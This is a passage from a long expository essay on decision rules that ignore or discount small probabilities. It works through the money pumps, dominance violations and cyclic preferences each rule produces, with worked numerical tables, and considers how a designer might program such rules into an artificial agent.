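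Suppose an agent ignores every probability below t. Ticket A gives a chance of exactly t of a very good prize, B is a modest good for certain, and C is nothing. The agent prefers B to C and, if the prize is large enough, A to B. A mixture that gives A with probability p < 1 and C otherwise has a p × t chance of the prize. This is below t, so the agent treats the mixture as worthless and prefers B. No such mixture beats B, however close p is to 1, which violates Continuity.

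Kosonen turns this into a scheme for taking the agent's money, adapted from one by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson. The cutoff is still one in a million and the prize is still a billion utils, so the agent values the ticket at 1,000 utils. The agent starts with a voucher that has a 0.999999999 probability of becoming the ticket and otherwise becomes nothing. The voucher's overall chance of yielding the prize is slightly under one in a million, so the agent values it at zero.

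A trader then offers to swap the voucher for the ticket, for a fee of 500 utils. The agent compares 1,000 − 500 = 500 with zero and accepts. If it had refused, it would have had only a one-in-a-billion chance of not getting the same ticket for free. An expected utility maximizer would value the swap at a billionth of 1,000 utils, or one millionth of a util. The trader could raise the voucher's probability closer to one, making the swap worth even less, and the agent would still pay 500 utils.

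This is not quite a money pump, because the agent does not lose for certain and its payment buys a real, though tiny, improvement in its chances. Kosonen therefore considers the scheme less worrying than the pump against agents that violate independence. In the agent's defense, an expected utility maximizer with unbounded utility also accepts a nearly certain loss whenever it pays Pascal's mugger. But that maximizer would never pay a fixed fee for a change in probability that shrinks toward zero. It's also odd that a rule meant to stop agents from caring about tiny probabilities makes them care so much about tiny differences in probability.

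Changing the test from p < t to p ≤ t hardly helps. The agent now ignores t itself, so any ticket it values must have a chance slightly above t, and adding a small enough risk of getting nothing keeps that chance above t. This avoids the violation just described, but Kosonen shows that it breaks a related axiom, Mixture Continuity. That axiom implies that if some mixtures of A and C are at least as good as B, there must be a lowest probability of A that makes the mixture at least as good as B. Here every probability above t is high enough and t is not, so there is no lowest one. The trader can also choose a ticket whose chance exceeds one in a million by less than 10⁻¹⁵, and the same voucher's chance is then at or below the cutoff.

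Adding a tie-breaker brings back the violation of Continuity. Suppose prospect D gives a one-in-ten-million chance of a superb prize, a 50% chance of a good one and otherwise nothing, and D⁻ is the same except that its superb prize is slightly smaller. The agent ignores the superb prizes and so rates D and D⁻ equally. That violates statewise dominance, since D is at least as good in every state and better in one. A designer could have the agent break ties in favor of the dominant option, so that it prefers D to D⁻. But mixing D with even the slightest chance of nothing reduces the chance of the good prize below 50%, so the agent prefers D⁻ to every such mixture. Kosonen concludes that an agent that ignores unlikely *outcomes* must give up either Continuity or statewise dominance.

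### A vague cutoff

Beckstead and Thomas suggest, without developing the idea, that a vague cutoff might ease the problem, because it is also vague which long shots are objectionable. A program needs a precise way to represent a vague cutoff, and a natural one is a range of cutoffs, say from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵.

An agent could draw a cutoff at random from a range for each decision. Its average behavior would then change gradually across the range, but a mugger could repeat an offer until the agent drew a low enough cutoff to consider it. If that happened half the time, it would happen at least once in five attempts about 97% of the time.

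A more cautious program would give up what it has only if every cutoff in the range favored the trade. This rule stops the trader with the voucher, because only cutoffs between the voucher's chance of the prize and the ticket's chance favor paying the fee. Under any other cutoff, the ticket and the voucher are either both worth about 1,000 utils or both worth nothing, so the fee is wasted.

The drawback is that the agent's choices depend on what it already has. Suppose it faces a one-in-a-million risk of a ruinous fire, and insurance is cheap. If it is uninsured, it will not buy a policy, because it would ignore the fire at a cutoff of 10⁻⁵. If it is already insured, it will keep its policy, because the policy is well worth the premium at a cutoff of 10⁻⁷. Its preferences have a gap, so they violate Completeness, the axiom that an agent can rank any two prospects. There is a separate money-pump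 argument for Completeness. The range also has a sharp upper end. The agent will buy a long shot with a probability of 10⁻⁵ if the prize is large enough, but never one with a slightly lower probability.

### A cutoff that varies

If the cutoff t is subjective, as Monton thinks, then no reasonable value is wrong, and the developer or the user can set t. Every copy of the agent still runs with some value of t and has the same jump at that value.

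Some lotteries consist entirely of unlikely outcomes that nobody should ignore, so a bigger change would be to let the cutoff vary with the situation. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure for deciding what to ignore, even one with a context-dependent cutoff, either brings back fanatical verdicts or produces cyclic preferences.

A simple rule shows how a circle can arise. Suppose that in each comparison the agent ignores any prize less than a thousandth as likely as the most likely prize on offer. It has three options:

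| Option | Chance of the prize | Prize in utils | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | certain | 1 | 1 |
| Y | 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Z | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 |

When choosing between X and Y, the agent counts both prizes and prefers Y. It also counts both when choosing between Y and Z, because Z's prize is a hundredth as likely as Y's, and it prefers Z. When choosing between X and Z, it ignores Z's prize and prefers X. A trader could lead it from X to Y to Z and back to X, charging a small fee for each trade.

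The designer could break the circle by setting one cutoff for the whole list of options. With all three available, the agent ignores Z's prize and takes Y. Without X, which it was not going to choose anyway, it switches to Z. Anyone who can add a harmless option can therefore steer the choice.

### A gradual reduction

The remaining proposal shrinks probabilities just above the cutoff without reducing them to zero. Kosonen, who calls this regressive discounting, considers it a partial solution. The agent will pay less for the ticket than before, but the trader can make up for that by offering a larger prize.

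How much this matters depends on whether the reduction removes the jump completely. Suppose the program replaces each probability p with a weight w(p):

- w(p) = 0 if p is at most t
- w(p) = 2(p − t) if p is between t and 2t
- w(p) = p if p is at least 2t

The weight now rises smoothly from zero and equals the true probability from 2t upward. A ticket with a 1.5-in-a-million chance at the same billion-util prize gets a weight of one in a million, so the agent values it at 1,000 utils, as before. A voucher that turns into this ticket with a probability of 0.999999999 is now worth only about three millionths of a util less, and the agent will give up no more than that to swap the voucher for the ticket.

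The trader can still collect a fee of 500 by raising the prize to about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ utils, but at that prize an ordinary expected utility maximizer would pay 250 for the same swap. The weights never rise more than twice as fast as the probabilities, so the agent never pays more than twice what the maximizer would. The agent no longer has the weakness created by the cutoff, but it still has the one that comes from unbounded utility, which it shares with the maximizer. If the weight still jumps at t, even slightly, Kosonen's objection applies in full, because the trader can collect any fee by making the prize large enough.

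Smoothing also leaves threshold timidity in place. Beckstead and Thomas note that their arguments apply equally to a smoother function. Under the weights above, one life at a probability just over t still outweighs 10⁸⁰ lives at a probability just under t, which count for nothing. The designer must also now choose both the cutoff and the point at which the weights rejoin the true probabilities. If they rejoin at 1.1t, the agent may pay up to eleven times what the maximizer would. If they rejoin at 100t, it pays at most about 1% more, but it underrates every danger with a probability below 100t.

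## Discarding unlikely outcomes or unlikely states

The simplest way to apply a cutoff is to compare it with the probability of each outcome. But anyone can split one outcome into many by describing it in more detail, and each part is less probable than the whole.

### One risk under two descriptions

Beckstead and Thomas imagine the devil offering someone ten years of happy life with a probability of one half. If the ten years count as a single outcome, its probability is far above any sensible cutoff, and the offer is excellent. But ten happy years could unfold in countless slightly different ways, each very improbable. An agent that treats each way as a separate outcome ignores them all, so it is indifferent to the offer.

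An agent can ignore harms in the same way. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) describes two military commanders, Boris and Doris, who want to test identical missiles and who ignore probabilities below 0.003. Each missile has a 0.004 chance of going astray and hitting an occupied building. Boris's would hit a building with 100 people in it, while Doris's would be equally likely to hit a building with 99 people or one with 101. Boris has to count a 0.004 chance of killing 100 people, which rules out the test. Doris faces two outcomes with a probability of 0.002 each, ignores both, and fires. The expected number of deaths is 0.4 in either case. If Doris's missile were equally likely to hit any of 400 buildings, each with a different number of people inside, she would fire even if it had a 90% chance of hitting one of them.

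A designer might lower the cutoff when the description gets finer. Barrington tests this with a third commander, Morris. Suppose his missile has a 0.0029 chance of going astray, just low enough to ignore, so he may fire. Someone then offers him a prize if the test succeeds, drawn at random from 1,000 different prizes. Each successful outcome now has a probability of about 0.001, and the cutoff has to drop below that or Morris will ignore everything. At the lower cutoff the malfunction counts again, so adding a reward for success has made the test impermissible.

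Another rule caps the total probability that the agent may ignore. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, objects that a cap does not settle *which* outcomes to ignore. In his game with 1,000 equally likely payoffs from −$1 to $998, an agent that may ignore 1% in total can drop ten payoffs. The game is worth $493.50 if the agent drops the ten highest, but if it drops the ten lowest, the game is worth $503.50 and appears to carry no risk of loss.

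The description also has to specify who bears the risk. In *Against the De Minimis Principle*, Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) point out that a risk can be negligible in every district of a country yet almost certain to kill someone in the country as a whole.

### Counting equally good outcomes as one

The natural fix is to treat two outcomes as the same whenever the agent is indifferent between them, which Kosonen calls Individuation by Preference. If an agent likes an apple exactly as much as a dollar, winning either one counts as the same outcome, and the agent adds their probabilities together. Irrelevant details, such as the serial number on the dollar bill, then can't reduce a prize's probability below the cutoff.

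This does not help with Doris, because 101 deaths are worse than 99, or with the devil's offer if some versions of the ten years are slightly happier than others. The repair works best for an agent with crude preferences, such as one that grades outcomes from 1 to 10, because such an agent will often be indifferent between outcomes, while one that computes utility to many decimal places will almost never be indifferent.

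The simple cutoff rule fails completely when the possible values form a continuum. Kosonen's example is an ideally sharp dart thrown at a board on which every point gives a different utility. The probability of hitting any particular point is zero, so the agent ignores every outcome, and no positive cutoff is low enough to prevent this. Beckstead and Thomas call it "completely hopeless" to apply the rule to a prize of *x* years of happy life, where *x* is a random number between 0 and 1. Expected utility theory uses an integral to value this prize at half a year.

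Kosonen acknowledges that such cases may be rare in practice. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a simulated dart has only finitely many landing points, but the agent's choice then depends on the number format. A typical generator of 64-bit random numbers between 0 and 1 has about 9 × 10¹⁵ equally likely values, while a 32-bit generator has about 17 million. With a cutoff of one in a trillion, the agent would ignore every value from the 64-bit generator and none from the 32-bit one.

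The forum post *Some thoughts on fanaticism* suggests merging neighboring outcomes until each group's probability is above the cutoff. This gives a sensible answer for the dart. But if the agent merges every improbable outcome with its neighbors, it no longer ignores anything. Suppose it merges the mugger's promise, a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of 10¹⁸ utils, into a group of good outcomes with a total probability of 10⁻¹². If it values the group at its average, the promise still contributes 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100 utils, and the agent hands over the wallet. To keep the wallet, it needs a way to tell which improbable outcomes to merge and which to drop.

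### Naive discounting and the free lottery ticket

Suppose some partition into outcomes is acceptable. In Kosonen's exact version of naive discounting, the agent scales up the probabilities left after the cutoff so that they sum to one. It then prefers the prospect with the higher expected utility under these new probabilities.

The agent is indifferent between having no ticket and having a free ticket with a chance below t of winning $1,000,000. It ignores the million-dollar outcome, so it values both prospects at zero. This violates statewise dominance, because the ticket is better than nothing if it wins and no worse if it loses. To show how basic this principle is, Kosonen quotes the philosopher Jeffrey Russell, who says he would rather be wrong than give up dominance reasoning.

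Monton replies that such violations should not count against probability discounting, because expected utility theory has them too. A prize for hitting one exact point with the sharp dart adds nothing to a prospect's expected utility, so an expected utility maximizer is also indifferent to receiving it for free. The parallel is limited, however, because the maximizer is indifferent only to improvements in states with a probability of exactly zero. An agent with a cutoff of one in a million is also indifferent to a free device that would prevent a disaster with a probability of one in two million.

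### Using the ignored outcomes to break ties

The obvious fix is to bring the ignored outcomes back when two prospects have the same score. The agent then compares their ordinary expected utilities, so it takes the free ticket. Kosonen calls this rule lexical discounting.

It still violates statewise dominance in a slightly more complicated case. Suppose the cutoff is 0.03, which is unrealistically high but keeps the arithmetic simple, and each dollar is worth one util.

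| | State 1 (49%) | State 2 (1%) | State 3 (1%) | State 4 (49%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 | 5.05 |
| B | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 | 5.00 |

B gives $90 more than A in state 2 and the same amount in every other state, yet A gets the higher score. The chance of winning $100 is 1% with A and 2% with B, so the agent removes that outcome from both and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. A's score is then 0.50 × $10 / 0.99, or about $5.05, and B's is 0.49 × $10 / 0.98, or $5. Since there is no tie to break, the agent chooses A. It would even pay four cents to swap B for A.

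The problem arises because raising a prize from $10 to $100 moves it from a common outcome to a rare one, which the agent ignores. Scaling does not cause this, since A's advantage would be larger, 5 against 4.90, if the agent counted ignored outcomes as zero, as Bernoulli did.

The same arithmetic is more worrying when the outcomes are harms. If all the sums in the table are losses, A scores −5.05 and B scores −5, so the agent prefers B, even though B loses $100 in state 2 and A loses only $10. An agent that searches for high-scoring plans could therefore raise a plan's score by making a moderate accident severe, as long as severe accidents stayed rare enough to ignore.

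### Ignoring states instead of outcomes

The agent in the table ignored state 2 when it evaluated B but not when it evaluated A. State discounting is meant to prevent this inconsistency. The agent ignores each *state* with a probability below t, scales up the remaining probabilities, and breaks ties by ordinary expected utility. With the same cutoff of 0.03, it ignores states 2 and 3 for both prospects. A and B are identical in states 1 and 4, so they tie, and the agent chooses B because its ordinary expected utility is 6.9, compared with 6 for A.

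The question of how to describe outcomes also arises for states, and Kosonen considers a parallel answer. On this answer, two possible worlds belong to the same state if each option under comparison does equally well in both. The division into states then depends on which options the agent is comparing.

This dependence can lead the agent in a circle. For example, a machine picks a whole number from 1 to 100 at random, and the probability cutoff is 0.02.

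| | Number 1 | Number 2 | Numbers 3–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| B | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| C | $1,000 | $1 | $1 |

- **A against B.** Numbers 1 and 2 have the same results, so they form one state with a probability of 0.02. That is not below the cutoff, so the agent counts it. A is worth $20 and B $10, and the agent prefers A.
- **B against C.** Number 1 is now a state by itself, with a probability of 0.01, and the agent ignores it. Otherwise B gives $10 and C gives $1, so it prefers B.
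- **A against C.** Numbers 1 and 2 are separate states, because C gives $1,000 on one and $1 on the other. The agent ignores both. On the remaining numbers C gives $1 and A gives nothing, so it prefers C.

The agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The cutoff moved in the previous section's circular example, but here it stays at 0.02, and only whether the numbers 1 and 2 are grouped together changes.

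Kosonen constructs another example of circular preferences without dividing the states by utility. A donor who ignores probabilities below 2% thinks there is a 5% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI. A malaria charity would save two lives and leave that risk unchanged. A pure AI safety project would cut the risk to 3%, and a mixed project would cut it to 4% and save one life. When comparing two options, the donor applies the cutoff to the probability that the choice between them determines whether the catastrophe happens. Choosing the pure project over the charity has a 2% chance of doing so, so the donor prefers the pure project. Choosing the mixed project over the charity has only a 1% chance, so the donor ignores it and prefers the charity, which saves two lives rather than one. Choosing the pure project over the mixed project also has only a 1% chance, so the donor prefers the mixed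 project because it saves a life.

Dividing the states by utility would not serve this donor well either. An AI catastrophe could happen in many ways, some worse than others. If each way had a tiny probability, the donor would ignore the chance of preventing a catastrophe even when that chance was high.

### Three ways of dividing up the states

Kosonen distinguishes three versions of state discounting by what the agent compares when it divides up the states.

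Under *pairwise* state discounting, the agent always compares options two at a time. When A, B and C are all available, it has no best choice, because it prefers some other option to each of them. A trader can exploit these cyclic preferences.

Under *set-dependent* state discounting, the agent divides the states once, using every available option. When A, B and C are available, the numbers 1 and 2 are separate states and the agent ignores both. B gives the most on the remaining numbers, so the agent chooses B. But if C is removed, the agent switches to A. This violates Contraction Consistency, the principle that an acceptable choice remains acceptable when other options are removed.

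Longer lists of options make this worse, because each new option can split the states further. Kosonen notes that when a donor considers additional projects for protecting the far future, the chance of making a difference may drop below the cutoff. A planner that compares thousands of plans at once could have no state above the cutoff.

Both versions also violate stochastic dominance. Kosonen keeps the probabilities and prizes of the earlier prospects A and B but attaches them to two separate coins, with a cutoff of 0.03:

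- Prospect A pays $10 if the first coin lands heads (50%), nothing for tails (49%), and $100 if it lands on its edge (1%).
- Prospect B pays $10 if the second coin lands heads (49%), nothing for tails (49%), and $100 if it lands on its edge (2%).

B gives the same 51% chance of at least $10 and a higher chance of $100. But the agent ignores every combination in which either coin lands on its edge, so it compares a coin that slightly favors heads with one that does not. The scores are again 5.05 and 5, and it chooses A. When the prizes depended on a shared set of four states, the same agent chose B. Its choice therefore depends on how the prizes are assigned to events, even when the chance of each prize is the same.

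Under *baseline* state discounting, the agent compares each option separately with the status quo, so other options cannot affect how the states are divided. This removes the circularity but brings back the violation of statewise dominance. Suppose the agent gets nothing if it does nothing. A pays $10 on the numbers 1 to 50 and $100 on 51. B pays $10 on 1 to 49 and $100 on 50 and 51. The agent counts the number 50 when it evaluates A and ignores it when it evaluates B, so A scores 5.05 and B scores 5, although B never pays less than A. When the status quo is the same in every state, dividing the states by utility groups them by outcome, so the rule is equivalent to lexical discounting.

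The status quo may also be hard to define for an artificial agent. Doing nothing is a clear baseline for a donor, but for a program already driving a car, doing nothing could mean holding the wheel still, braking, or handing over control.

A designer could avoid these shifts by fixing one list of states in advance and using it for every option and every decision. The agent would then be an expected utility maximizer that ignores some states. Its preferences could not form a cycle, and with the tie-breaker it would never choose a statewise dominated option. But it would still choose the wrong coin, and its behavior would depend on how finely the designer had divided the states.

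### What deleting a state does to other choices

An agent may have good reason to ignore a state when considering one act, but that state can matter to other acts. Barrington's example is a person who has promised not to play the trumpet while his housemate Leonard is home. Leonard sleeps at home one random night a year, so the chance that he is home tonight is 1/365. With a cutoff of 1/350, the person ignores that possibility and plays.

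A rich friend then offers the person a bet that pays $1 billion if Leonard is home and costs one cent if he is not. The bet is worth about $2.7 million on average, but the person has discarded the only state in which it pays, so it looks like a certain loss of one cent.

This alone may not trouble a defender of the rule, which is meant to refuse improbable prizes. Barrington's next step is harder to answer. Suppose the designer lets the cutoff vary by act, so that the person ignores Leonard when deciding whether to play but counts him when deciding whether to bet. The friend now offers a choice of two equally good trumpets. To accept the bet, the person plays the gold one, and to decline it, the silver one. Gold is clearly better, but no cutoff gives that result. If the person ignores Leonard, gold costs a cent and offers nothing in return. If the person counts him, gold risks breaking the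 promise, which Barrington treats as an absolute duty that no sum of money can outweigh.

The trumpet example depends on that absolute duty. If waking Leonard were only finitely bad, the person could take him into account for both trumpets, and a large enough prize would make gold the better choice. So the example is strongest against a designer who wants to combine a cutoff with prohibitions that nothing can override. Such a designer may be especially tempted by a cutoff, because without one, the small chance of accidentally violating a prohibition would rule out almost every action.

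Deletion also makes the agent insensitive to differences between risks that fall below the threshold. Barrington describes a clinician who ignores risks below 1 in 500,000 and has two vaccines, one with a 1 in 100 million chance of killing the patient and one with a 1 in a million chance. After deletion, the vaccines look equally safe. A tie-breaker would favor the safer one only if the two were otherwise exactly equal, so the clinician would choose the more dangerous vaccine if its injection stung slightly less.

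### Filtering out dominated options first

Many of these failures involve dominance, so a designer might have the agent discard every dominated option before it applies the cutoff. Monton proposes adding dominance to the rule, and Kosonen considers a filter for both statewise and stochastic dominance. Kosonen thinks the filter looks ad hoc, though some people may accept that in return for more sensible choices. An engineer could program such a filter and would care more about whether it works than whether it is ad hoc.

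Barrington doubts that it does, giving the example of a surgeon choosing between two brain implants for a patient with severe depression. The first works if the patient has one set of genes, the second if she has another, and each set has a probability of 0.499. In the remaining 0.002 of cases, either implant will paralyze her, but the second will also cure her depression. The second is plainly better. If the surgeon ignores the 0.002, the implants tie, and statewise dominance does not break the tie, because each works in a state where the other fails.

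A filter for *stochastic* dominance does handle this case. Both implants have the same chance of a cure without paralysis and the same chance of no effect, and the second has the better result in the remaining cases. But a slight change makes that filter fail too. If the first implant's genes have a probability of 0.4991 and the second's 0.4989, neither option dominates, and the surgeon prefers the first implant however much worse it is when something goes wrong. Beckstead and Thomas note more generally that adding dominance does not help when one option *almost* dominates another.

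The filter can even create circular preferences. An example uses the earlier table of four states and the lexical rule with a cutoff of 0.03, and adds an option B*. This option is the same as B except that it pays $10.02 instead of $10 in state 1 and loses one cent in state 4.

- B* scores 5.005 and B scores 5. Neither dominates the other, so the agent prefers B* to B.
- B dominates A, so the filter removes A and the agent prefers B to A.
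- A scores 5.05 and B* scores 5.005. The lost cent means that B* does not dominate A, so the agent prefers A to B*.

Without the filter, the agent would have ranked A first, B* second and B last, which is a bad but consistent order. With the filter, a trader can exchange the agent's A for B at no charge, then collect a fraction of a cent for exchanging B for B* and again for exchanging B* for A. The first exchange has to be free because B would no longer dominate A if there were a fee.

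The original mistake about A and B came from looking at each prize separately. Both give a 51% chance of *at least* $10, and an agent that used this probability would not penalize B for turning some of its $10 prizes into $100 prizes. *More on discounting small probabilities* (Pruss, 2022) takes this approach by applying the cutoff to events, such as winning at least $10. This has the same effect as trimming the extremes of the utility function, which is closely related to tail discounting.

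## Discarding the best and worst tails

An agent that uses tail discounting ranks an option's outcomes from worst to best and ignores a small amount of probability at each end. It ignores an outcome only if the chance of doing at least that well, or at least that badly, is below the cutoff, however improbable the outcome is by itself. This avoids most of the failures of the earlier rules, but it makes the agent's choices depend on what else it thinks might happen, including things it cannot affect.

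### The procedure

Kosonen gives an exact version, which a program could carry out for each option as follows:

1. List the outcomes from worst to best, with their probabilities.
2. Remove probability t from the bottom of the list and t from the top. If a slice ends partway through an outcome, remove only that part of its probability.
3. Divide the remaining probabilities by 1 − 2t, so that they sum to one.
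4. Calculate the expected utility of what is left. This is the option's score.
5. Choose the option with the highest score, and break ties by ordinary expected utility.

A good test is the earlier choice between prospects A and B, where lexical discounting led the agent to choose A even though B was plainly better. With a cutoff of 0.03, we can treat each prospect as 100 equally likely tickets and remove the three best and the three worst.

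| | Pay $0 | Pay $10 | Pay $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, all tickets | 49 | 50 | 1 |
| A, after trimming | 46 | 48 | 0 |
| B, all tickets | 49 | 49 | 2 |
| B, after trimming | 46 | 48 | 0 |

Both prospects now score 48 × $10 / 94, or about $5.11. The agent breaks the tie by ordinary expected utility, which is $6 for A and $6.90 for B, and chooses B.

The partial removal in step 2 is easy to overlook. In the simplest definition that Beckstead and Thomas give, an outcome is either wholly in a tail or wholly outside it. A program written that way would remove the $100 tickets and keep every $10 ticket, which brings back the old scores of 5.05 for A and 5.00 for B, and with them the wrong choice. Beckstead and Thomas deal with this in a footnote, where they restate the rule as a formula. Let u₁ be the utility of the worst outcome, u₂ that of the next worst, and so on, and let pₖ be the chance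 of doing at least as well as uₖ. Leaving aside the tie-breaker, the score is

u₁ + r(p₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃)(u₃ − u₂) + …

where r(p) is 0 if p is at most t, 1 if p is at least 1 − t, and (p − t)/(1 − 2t) in between. For B, the chance of at least $10 is 0.51, which becomes 0.48/0.94, and the chance of at least $100 is 0.02, which becomes zero. The formula makes tail discounting an extreme case of risk-weighted expected utility theory, the philosopher Lara Buchak's account of how a rational agent may give extra weight to the worst or best outcomes. Some of the arguments for that theory therefore also support tail discounting.

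### Why the partition stops mattering

Splitting an outcome into several slightly different ones spreads its probability over neighboring places in the ranking, but it hardly changes the chance of doing at least that well. The devil's offer of ten happy years therefore keeps nearly all its value however finely the agent describes those years. The agent can also value a prize of *x* years, with *x* drawn at random between 0 and 1. Naive discounting ignores every outcome of this prize, because each exact value of *x* has probability zero. An agent that discards the tails ignores only the shortest and longest lives, and the rest average half a year.

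Barrington's commanders also get nearly the same result under trimming. With their cutoff of 0.003, trimming leaves Boris with a 0.001 chance of killing 100 people and Doris with a 0.001 chance of killing 99. Each now counts about 0.1 expected deaths, so having two possible targets no longer lets Doris ignore the risk. However, this figure leaves out three quarters of the true expected deaths.

The rule also respects stochastic dominance. If one option dominates another, it is at least as good at every place in the ranking, so its trimmed average cannot be lower. If the averages tie, the dominant option has the higher ordinary expected utility. The score depends only on the probability of each outcome, so the agent prefers B to A whether the prizes depend on four shared states or on two separate coins. Under state discounting, that change reversed the choice.

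### Capping the extremes

Kosonen also describes a rule called stochastic discounting, in which the agent caps extreme outcomes instead of deleting them. For outcomes with positive utility, it adds up

p₁u₁ + p₂(u₂ − u₁) + p₃(u₃ − u₂) + …

and stops before the first probability below t. Here u₁ is the lowest positive utility and pₖ is again the chance of getting at least uₖ. Anything better than the last level in the sum counts as if it were at that level. The agent treats negative utilities as a mirror image, adds the two totals, and breaks ties by ordinary expected utility. A and B both score 0.51 × $10 = $5.10, since the extra $90 has a probability below 0.03 in each, and the agent again chooses B.

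This calculation needs a zero point to separate good outcomes from bad ones. In the absolute form, zero is a fixed neutral level of utility. In the baseline form, it is the utility the agent would have if it did nothing, so the agent caps gains and losses instead of final results.

Kosonen shows the difference with an agent that has a cutoff of 0.02 and must choose between two options. The first has a 1% chance of losing $1,000 and otherwise pays $10. The second pays $1 for certain. An agent with no money ignores the loss under either form, so it scores the first option at 0.99 × $10 = $9.90 and takes it. If the agent already owns $2,000, nothing changes under the baseline form. Under the absolute form, the loss now counts because the agent would still be above zero after it. The first option leaves the agent with at least $1,000 for certain and with $2,010 at a probability of 0.99, so it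 scores $1,000 + 0.99 × $1,010 = $1,999.90. The second option scores $2,001, so the agent takes it.

It is odd that having savings would make an agent guard against a loss it would ignore if it had nothing. The same can happen to an altruistic agent that counts all the value in the world, including past value. If it learns that history went better than it had thought, it may stop ignoring a small risk of disaster, because the total would now stay positive even if the disaster happened. Tail discounting avoids this problem when the added value is the same in every outcome. Adding $2,000 to each outcome leaves their order unchanged, so the agent trims the loss and takes the first option with or without the savings.

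Pruss proposed a cap that does not require a zero point. The agent finds the lowest value that it has at most a t/2 chance of exceeding, and treats anything better as equal to that value. It raises the worst values in the same way. In his game with 1,000 equally likely payoffs from −$1 to $998, a total allowance t of 1% lowers the five highest payoffs to $993 and raises the five lowest to $4. The game is still worth $498.50, and the agent no longer has to choose which payoffs to drop. Pruss includes no tie-breaker, but a designer would want to add one, because without it the agent is indifferent to a free lottery ticket with a small enough chance of winning. He also suggests applying the cap to whole policies, so that the agent does not turn down the same small chance forever.

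### Dependence on background beliefs

The rule in effect caps utility at the level where the upper tail begins, and that level depends on what the agent already expects. Let H be the level of utility that the agent thinks it has a chance t of reaching anyway. If a mugger promises more than H, and the agent gives the promise a probability p far below t, the promise is worth roughly p × H at most, however large it is.

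Suppose Pascal's cutoff is 10⁻¹² and he thinks he has only that chance of living more than 50,000 happy days. He gives the mugger a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of keeping his word, so the promise is worth at most 5 × 10⁻¹² utils and Pascal keeps his wallet. But suppose he also thinks he has a one in a thousand chance of going to heaven and enjoying 10¹⁸ happy days there. The mugger's 10¹⁸ days are then no longer in the tail, so the promise is worth about 100 utils, as it would be to an expected utility maximizer. Pascal hands over his wallet, which is worth 1 util. Kosonen notes that someone with such beliefs would seldom ignore anything. The mugger could also succeed by first persuading Pascal that he has a small chance of vast rewards for some unrelated reason, rather than by making the promise more credible.

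*In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett 2024) gives an example about charitable giving. A donor can save 1,000 lives for certain or fund research that has a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of producing 10²⁷ happy lives. With any ordinary cutoff, the donor discards the research's only chance of success and saves the 1,000. The choice changes if there is also a 1% chance that those 10²⁷ lives will exist whatever the donor does. Trimming then removes the same small probability from the top of both options and leaves most of the 1%. Funding the research raises that 1% by 10⁻¹⁸, which adds a billion lives in expectation, so the donor funds it.

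Background facts can also make the agent ignore things it should count. In a case based on one from Beckstead and Thomas, the cutoff is one in a million, and there is exactly that chance that a distant galaxy contains a billion happy lives. The agent cannot affect the galaxy, but it can choose between two projects:

- The first would create a billion lives with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, in circumstances where the galaxy is empty.
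- The second would create 10²¹ lives with a probability of one in a million, in exactly the circumstances where the galaxy is inhabited.

The second project offers a trillion times as many lives as the first, at a trillion times the probability. The agent still chooses the first, because it raises the total chance of a billion lives just above the cutoff, while the second adds lives only in the tail that the agent ignores.

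Small changes to middling probabilities are less exotic than these examples. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, points out that a voter's candidate usually has some intermediate chance of winning, which one vote raises very slightly. Likewise, an effort to prevent human extinction might lower the risk from 50% to a tiny fraction less than 50%. Discarding the tails leaves a shift in the middle intact, and step 3 then divides by 1 − 2t, so the agent is very slightly more fanatical about the shift than an expected value maximizer.

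### Measuring from a baseline

One repair is to trim the differences that an option makes instead of its final outcomes. For each state, the agent subtracts what would have happened anyway from the option's outcome. It then ranks the resulting gains and losses, and trims and averages them as before. Kosonen calls this Baseline Tail Discounting, and Barrett, who is inclined to accept it, calls it difference-making discounting. The 10²⁷ lives that might exist regardless now cancel out. The research has only a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of making a difference, which the donor ignores, and Pascal can likewise keep his wallet even if he believes in heaven.

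The cost is stochastic dominance. Barrett's example has five equally likely states, and a cutoff of 0.2 keeps the table small.

| Happy lives | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exist anyway | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Added by the gamble | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Added by the sure gain | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total with the gamble | 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
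| Total with the sure gain | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The agent discards the gamble's only winning outcome, so it scores the gamble at 0 and the sure gain at 1. But the possible totals are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1,000 with the gamble, and 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 with the sure gain. The gamble gives at least as high a chance of reaching any given total, and a higher chance of exceeding 5.

Barrett accepts this result because he thinks a choice should depend only on what the agent can change. He would keep dominance reasoning for the differences that options make but not for totals. He also points out, following Jeffrey Russell, that expected value theory cannot fully combine stochastic dominance with indifference to the background either, once it allows unlimited value and games like St Petersburg. Barrett's defense is fair if the agent's job is to make a difference. But choosing the sure gain is hard to defend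 if its job is to make the world turn out well, since the agent then passes up a better distribution of totals because of where the existing lives happened to fall.

The baseline form also requires more information. A program can trim an option's final outcomes using only the probability of each one, but to trim differences, it must estimate what would have happened without the program in each state and compare that with the option's result there.

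### Quantile discounting

Tarsney describes a rule that protects the middle of the range without using a baseline. The agent ranks each option's outcomes from worst to best and compares the two options place by place, such as the worst 1% with the worst 1% and the median with the median. If the first option is better over no more than a share t of the places, and the second is better over at least some larger share, the agent chooses the second, however large the first option's advantage is. Tarsney calls this quantile discounting because statisticians call a place in such a ranking a quantile.

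The donor with the 1% background chance now gives to the charity, because the research is ahead over only 10⁻¹⁸ of the ranking and the charity is ahead by 1,000 lives everywhere else. The rule also never favors a stochastically dominated option, because such an option is ahead nowhere. However, it can produce cyclic preferences, in which the agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Tarsney proves that no rule that protects an agent so completely from negligible probabilities can avoid such cycles without giving up something even harder to deny.

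### Cibinel's dilemma

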